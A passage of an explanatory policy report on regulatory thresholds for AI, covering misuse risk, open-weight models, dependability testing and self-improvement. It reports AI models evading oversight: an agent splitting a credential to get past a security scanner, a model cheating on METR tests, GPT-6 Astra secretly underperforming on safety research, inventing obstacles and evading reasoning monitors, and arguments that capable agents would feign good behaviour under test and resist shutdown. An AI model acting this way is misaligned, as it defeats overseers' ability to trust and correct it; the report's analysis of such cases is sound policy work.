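The number of people who would try to misuse a model is harder to estimate. User numbers, which some laws take into account, give a rough estimate for common crimes. If one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, a model with 100 million users has 10,000 fraudsters. User numbers are a poor guide to biological terrorism, because the few groups that might attempt it would seek out the most helpful model regardless of how many other people used it.

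Estimating marginal risk requires a comparison with the tools attackers already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that regulators should judge the risks of open models against alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) found that existing research could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

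OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and compared it with other models. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk. This is a better test than examining the model with its safeguards on, because attackers would remove them.

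### What developers' threat reports show

Companies that host their models can also look for misuse as it happens. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, similar methods for largely autonomous attacks had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated.

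The 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform and ran the whole operation on stolen access keys. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

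One of the biological cases shows how the parts of misuse potential interact. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to affect how easily it spreads and evades the immune system. The request came through a platform that Anthropic's access controls had failed to keep out. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the researchers had an alternative.

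The company does not claim that the scientists in these cases meant harm. Research on how a virus might become more dangerous can also help people make vaccines, so even a developer that sees every message may not be able to identify misuse.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The only misuse case in the report that involved them was an attempt to copy a model's abilities, and all the other cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This fits the idea that strong safeguards can outweigh greater capability. But Fable and Mythos had also been available for a shorter time, and Mythos to fewer people, so safeguards may not be the only reason for the difference.

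### The limits of companies' own data

Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse. Even a full count would be hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If that number doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse, more users or better detection.

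A company can report only the misuse it detects. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that did not retain its messages, and a developer has no records to inspect when attackers run its open-weight model on their own computers. Threat reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse occurs, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic released its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, as the radio station WDBO noted. It had reasons to present itself as vigilant and its competitors' safeguards as lax, although the report also includes embarrassing details, such as banned customers returning within days. Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's and report incidents. Evaluators with access to misuse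 records could check whether the published cases were representative.

### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares their cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap in both cyber and general ability.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
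|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability index, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The most capable at each time | 4 months on average |

Both GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.AI. The gap in AISI's tests had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch's October figure does not show that it is still closing. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well below the leading closed models.

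The safeguards on these models are weak even before anyone removes them. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped exploit software flaws and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should reach a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because others can remove its safeguards after release. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The largest models take more money and skill to modify, but Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can publish a version without safeguards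 for ordinary users to download. The developer can't monitor those users, ban them or take the model back. Tse and colleagues support the lower threshold even though three of them work for Z.AI, which would have to meet the stricter standard.

Opponents of a lower threshold point to the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study its inner workings, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Defenders can also use these models against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents attacked its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the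 non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Opponents also argue that restricting a model achieves little if attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if their capabilities grew.

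Whether an equivalent exists depends on what attackers can use. A closed model with the same test scores is a poor substitute if its safeguards hold. But if attackers can defeat those safeguards for $58, as with Grok 4.5, an open-weight model of equal ability adds much less risk. The open-weight model would still let them avoid monitoring and bans, and it might be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

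The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest for the first freely available model with a dangerous ability. Once several such models are available, holding back another does little good. In the invented example, model B adds 180 expected deaths a year if it is the first, but almost none if an equal model is already available. The regulator would still need the fixed baseline discussed earlier to stop a series of small steps from adding up to a large one.

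Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models corrected afterwards. But in October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models, though its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Before allowing a filtered model a higher threshold, a regulator should therefore test it after fine-tuning.

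US policy has so far treated open models more leniently than closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, leaves out open ones.

### Tiered access

Regulators can restrict access to a model that crosses a misuse threshold without banning it. *MAIAM* proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could download basic models meant for learning. Models for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as their capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could download them.

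A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The model would get the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer could not get lighter treatment for a dangerous model by calling it educational. *MAIAM* recommends that independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, define the tiers.

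Suppose that model A's developer, in the invented example, gives vetted scientists full access and everyone else access with safeguards. If 5% of attackers pass the vetting and get the model's full help, they add 10 expected deaths a year. Another 75% have ordinary accounts, and a tenth of them get past the safeguards, which adds 15. The total of 25 is still within the limit, and legitimate scientists can use the model without being refused.

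NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends a similar system for specialised tools, with rules for judging a tool's risk and verifying that users are legitimate. But Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, some at real institutions, so someone would have to check the user's project as well as their identity.

Vetting also fails if people can build the restricted tool themselves. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents could weaken rules that restrict access to individual tools. A regulator would then have to consider access to the coding agents as well.

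Developers can also widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more broadly through its own servers, and finally published the weights. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the protection ends once the weights are public. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

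### Responsibility for what users do

A developer could object that misuse thresholds punish it for other people's crimes. Two companies might build equally capable models with equally good safeguards, but the one with more customers would have more criminal users and could cross the threshold first. Neither company controls how many terrorists there are or which other models those terrorists can use.

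The objection is weaker against a threshold that triggers precautions than against one that assigns blame. Pharmacies, for example, must lock up certain drugs even if none of their customers has ever misused one. The developer also decides who gets access, how strong the safeguards are and whether to release the weights. A regulator could choose the assumed number of attackers and the baseline, use the same figures for similar models, and judge each developer on the factors it controls.

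The objection is convincing if the threshold depends on how much misuse a company reports. Anthropic would then look more dangerous than a competitor that never checked, and every company would have a reason to stop looking. Regulators should use such reports to correct their estimates and improve safeguard tests. They should penalise companies for failing to look for misuse or for concealing it, rather than for finding it.

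## Judging whether a system is dependable over time

Misuse thresholds cover harm that people cause deliberately with a model. An AI system can also cause harm while doing ordinary work for an honest user, by making mistakes or by doing things nobody authorised. A regulator can guard against this by setting rules according to a system's dependability, meaning how consistently it does what it was authorised to do over long tasks, long periods and changed conditions. The system starts under strict rules, such as human approval of every decision, and the rules loosen once it has built up a good enough record.

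Utah began a small trial of this approach on 5 October 2026, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

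Most of the thresholds described so far impose controls when someone finds a sign of danger, whereas a dependability threshold keeps strict controls in place until someone produces evidence of good behaviour. This gives the developer a reason to collect that evidence.

### Four kinds of failure

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or changing records. It can be undependable in several ways, and each needs a different kind of test.

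| Kind of failure | Example | How testers can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | The agent refunds a customer the wrong amount | Count errors over many different tasks |
| Inconsistency between runs | It grants a request once and refuses the same request the next time | Repeat the same task |
| Decline under new conditions | It follows an instruction for an hour but forgets it after ten | Change the wording, the tools or the length of the task |
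| Deliberate departure from instructions | It works around a block it was told to respect | Give it a reason and an opportunity, then inspect everything it did |

A failure can be "deliberate" even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't want anything. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Counting errors during testing works poorly for this kind of failure, because the errors may appear only outside the tests.

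A single model can fail in more than one way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and tested internally. The model became worse at remembering its instructions under the new conditions of long runs, and it also departed from instructions deliberately. When a security scanner stopped it from using an access credential to look for other systems' private solutions, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

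OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can interrupt it. A monitor that judges one action at a time could have approved each step of the credential trick. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not just the result. It adds that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a regulator needs to record how bad each failure was as well as how many there were.

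### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from the non-profit METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, and the AI usually works faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely run unattended for 16 hours.

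METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the professionals took. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent results from METR's data file as of October 2026.

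| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
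| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 336 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost the same. A regulator who looked only at the 50% horizons would see a large improvement in dependability that the 80% horizons don't show.

The figures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein stressed that the result for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy".

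Cheating can make the measurement useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest would be the most sensible choice for a dependability threshold, since an agent that breaks the rules to finish a task has not done what it was authorised to do.

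### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would give important work to someone who fails half the time. To get from a 50% horizon to the success rates that regulators care about, we need to know how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon H is its half-life. For a task of length t:

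chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. For a horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
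| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) shortens the tasks a system can complete by a factor of about ten. METR currently estimates that time horizons, the lengths of task that systems can complete at a given reliability, double about every 129 days. If that trend continues and the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon would reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon did.

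Ord suggested a possible reason for the pattern: a long task may consist of many steps that all have to go right, and agents may be bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, humans succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### How well the constant rate fits

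The constant-rate formula predicts that an 80% horizon will be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that it was a quarter to a sixth as long. The formula also predicts too long an 80% horizon for all six models in the table above. Four of those predictions are within METR's confidence intervals, but the errors all go in the same direction, which suggests that the formula overestimates success rates on short tasks.

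The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. METR's own curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8, which gives a 99% horizon of 3.4 minutes, while Ord's formula gives 15 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement. Kwa and colleagues write that they have too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, and METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A regulator who wants 99% success has to test for it directly.

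Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in February 2026 that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If so, an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao proves that these curves can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

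Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. Success therefore falls by 27% over the first hour of task length but by only about 6% an hour between four and eight hours. The decline slows because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all of its remaining successes come from easy ones. This makes the agent look as if it becomes more reliable as it works.

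Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours of exposure to failure. Two one-hour runs are harder than one two-hour run if failures are concentrated at the start, and easier if they are concentrated towards the end.

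In METR's data, Zhao found no reliable sign that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For all five leading models in the older data set, two short runs were easier than one run of the same total length, which suggests that failure becomes more likely over time. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had actually been timed on. Longer tasks might also be harder per minute, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers could settle the question by testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Until they do, a regulator shouldn't assume that a good record on one-hour tasks carries over to ten-hour ones.

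### Benchmarks and real work

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. This is a fair criticism of how people read the graph, although the 80% figures partly answer it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the deeper objection that the tasks themselves are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of them, that agents don't have to deal with anyone else, and that a mistake has severe consequences in very few tasks. An agent can often try again after deleting a file in such a test, which may not be possible after deleting a company's customer database.

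Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about their staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's number to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The extrapolations gave task lengths 41 times greater than Google's figure and 33 times greater than OpenAI's. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by timing outsiders who don't know the project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, so a regulator should want results from the kind of work the system will do.

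An average can also hide dependable behaviour. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always gets right, they could depend on it for those even though its average is about 50%, and might need to supervise only the others.

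### Measuring reliability directly

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure dependability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one simulating airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

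Their measure of consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time gets a consistency score of 0, and one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a threshold for consistency needs a separate requirement for success. If runs are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

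Rabanser and colleagues found that models became much more capable over 24 months but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models coped well with broken tools but could still falter when a request was reworded. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately on average. On the general tasks, though, they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which people need to know to decide what to check.

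The overall score deliberately excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get an excellent average. The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results are a reason to doubt that models will automatically become dependable as they improve, but they come from a narrow set of tasks. The customer service set had only 26 tasks after the researchers removed those with known errors. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, and even if all 130 were independent and succeeded, a true failure rate of 2% would still be quite possible.

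Rabanser and colleagues recommend that dependability requirements rise with a system's autonomy. A coding agent that fails one time in ten can still be very useful if a programmer reviews its code before using it, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking. A regulator could therefore set several dependability thresholds for one system, with a low one for giving suggestions and a much higher one for acting alone.

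### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100, a system has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials by luck. After 300 clean trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. In general:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

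Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

After 100 patients without a serious error, the physicians in Utah could rule out only error rates above about 3%. After 500, they could rule out rates above 0.6%. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none occurred among the first 500. Five hundred cases are probably enough for acne creams, because a bad choice rarely does lasting damage, but far too few for blood thinners, where an error rate of one in 1,000 could kill people. The number of supervised cases should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do. If the company adds a new group of drugs, the count for those drugs should start at zero.

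AI developers can run trials much faster than doctors can. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $2.6 million, which a large developer could easily afford. But a developer that ran one task 30,000 times would learn only how dependable the system is on that task. It would be harder to find 30,000 different tasks that resemble the real work and to check every result.

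Engineers in other industries have dealt with much stricter requirements. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels by how often a system may fail dangerously. The table below lists the limits for systems that operate continuously. The last column shows the rule above applied to a single system.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed to show it by testing |
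|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Testing a railway signal for 34,000 years is impractical, so the standard also requires particular methods of design, analysis and checking, which become more demanding at each level. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone isn't enough. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that the failure rates expected of aircraft software would take far too long to demonstrate, even with many copies under test at once. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this is valid only if the programs fail independently,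 and checking that would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, if we know nothing else about it. By the same reasoning, if the Utah system handled 500 patients without an error, it would have about an even chance of handling the next 500 without one. To be more confident, an engineer needs other evidence, such as a simple design that people can analyse.

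Engineers can read the program in a railway signal and work out what it will do in each situation, but nobody can yet do this with the billions of weights in a large model. However, a model is easy to copy. With 10,000 copies working at once, a developer could collect the 34 years of operation needed for level 1 in about 30 hours, and the 3,400 years needed for level 3 in four months. Level 4 would take almost three and a half years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model. Because the copies would all share the same flaws, they would need to work in conditions as varied as those the system will face.

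For the most dangerous uses, it therefore makes more sense to limit the damage a failure can do. An agent that can propose changes to a power grid but can't carry them out can be safe even at a failure rate far too high for it to be useful, because a person or a simple, well-understood program has to approve each change first.

### Agents that may be impossible to test safely

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that this assumption fails for agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. The five co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

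Suppose developers train a long-term planning agent to get as much reward as possible, where reward is a score they control and may at some point withhold. The agent would then get more reward by preventing humans from interfering, if it had the chance. Cohen and colleagues think other long-term planners would have a similar incentive to deceive people and resist control, since human interference could upset almost any plan.

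A capable planner would also see that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved in a test, so it would do best to behave well until it could misbehave successfully. Testers could find out what it would really do only by giving it a real opportunity to escape their control, which might cause the disaster they were trying to prevent. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen and Russell worked, presents this as the central dilemma in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

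Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault. If the fault would cause a failure in 1% of trials, 300 clean trials reduce that chance to about 0.5%. But if the fault is a disposition to misbehave only when it will succeed, the system passes every trial whether or not it has the fault, so the chance is still 10% after 300 or even 30,000 clean trials.

One reply is to make the tests harder to recognise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* proposes using game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties who anticipate each other's choices, to examine whether a test result supports a claim of safety. For example, if one in ten apparent opportunities to misbehave were a disguised test, an agent that took every opportunity would have an 88% chance of being caught within 20. This works for repeated small violations but poorly for a single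 catastrophic one, because any given opportunity would have a 90% chance of being real. It also requires that the agent can't tell tests from real opportunities, and recent models have become better at recognising tests.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) shares many of the same worries, including that an agent might behave well until a set date after its release. He proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own. For instance, a regulator could require human approval after a certain number of actions. Officials can check such a limit without knowing what the agent would do if it had more freedom. The limit gives less protection if the reviewer sees only single steps, each of which may look harmless, as in OpenAI's case of the divided credential.

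Today's models do misbehave in tests, and quite openly. METR found the visible cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both good and bad test results would then be hard to interpret, which is close to what Cohen and colleagues predicted.

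The most relevant evidence so far came on 4 November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

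OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and an ordinary reliability test would have missed it too, because a model that completes 13% of difficult items on average just looks weak. Testers would see the difference only by comparing matched tasks, and they would need roughly 500 items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the drop, but linked it to ethical doubts that the model had expressed. It said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

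The case shows that a current model can depart from its instructions in a way that resembles honest failure, so a regulator can't treat every error as an accident. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was planning to escape anyone's control. Cohen and colleagues' argument is strongest as a reason not to give very capable agents freedom based on test results alone. It supports a ban less fully, because it doesn't establish the level of capability at which testing stops working. Capability tests might not reveal that level either, if the agent can underperform on them.

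### When a new model arrives every few months

A track record applies to a particular version of a system, and a developer may change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards several times before replacing the model itself. Suppose a model is in use for 120 days. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it would have to complete 250 tasks a day without a failure until its last day. At 25,000 tasks a day, this would take a little over a day. Track records can therefore work for common tasks, such as answering customers, but they will come too late for rare ones, such as managing an emergency at a chemical plant.

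A successor can also be worse. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Reuters reported on 28 September that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A regulator that had let the new version inherit an older one's good record would have had no reason to test for this. OpenAI did test the model, but only its own standards required the company to hold it back.

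Progress in one respect can hide a decline in another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instructed it to. It also had a new habit of underperforming on safety research, which even a year of excellent results from Sol would not have predicted.

Some evidence from one model carries over to later ones. After its long-running model failed, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. A developer can run such tests on every later model to see whether an old problem has come back, though they don't show whether the new model has problems of its own. A developer's record of reporting incidents promptly and withdrawing bad models is also some evidence of how it will handle its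 next model, but little evidence of how that model will behave.

A regulator could therefore let the developer keep its tests and procedures but require fresh evidence that each new model is dependable before it acts alone. The new model could run alongside the old one for a time while people compare their decisions. Small updates could face a shorter trial than a newly trained model. Hospitals and other cautious customers could stay with the approved version until the new one had a record, provided the developer agreed to keep the old version running. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals in the US Congress to require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. Those proposals would fit this approach better than a single test before release.

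If assessment starts again with each new model, a safer model would spend its first months under stricter rules than the worse one it replaces. Regulators can lessen this problem by accepting results from tests given to both models. They should be most reluctant to do so where a failure would be irreversible, because the new model's first serious error could also be the first sign that it differs from the old one.

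## Setting a line at which development must stop or wait

Most of the controls described so far limit how people use a finished model. The strictest thresholds apply earlier, and a developer that crosses one must stop work on more capable models or wait before continuing. The 2026 proposals mostly target AI systems that help build their own successors.

### Why legislators single out self-improvement

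Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, which then do the next round of research faster. In October 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned in a paper that this could compress years of progress into months or less. A few thousand people now develop the leading models. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an AI researcher, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper.

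Faster progress leaves less time for oversight. Suppose an evaluation takes three months and a developer finishes a new model every six months, so the evaluators have three months to spare before the next one. If the developer works four times as fast, it will have built two more models by the time they finish testing the first.

The cycle also runs inside the company, so a rule that applies at release comes too late. A developer could spend months using an unreleased model for research. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) predicted that outsiders would struggle to track this, because companies guard their methods.

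The speed of the cycle is uncertain. Hinton and his co-authors accept that a shortage of chips, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But oversight can fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that puts the possible speed-up at 2 to 20 times. Even a twofold speed-up would halve the time available for testing each model.

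### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before starting development and get the department's approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

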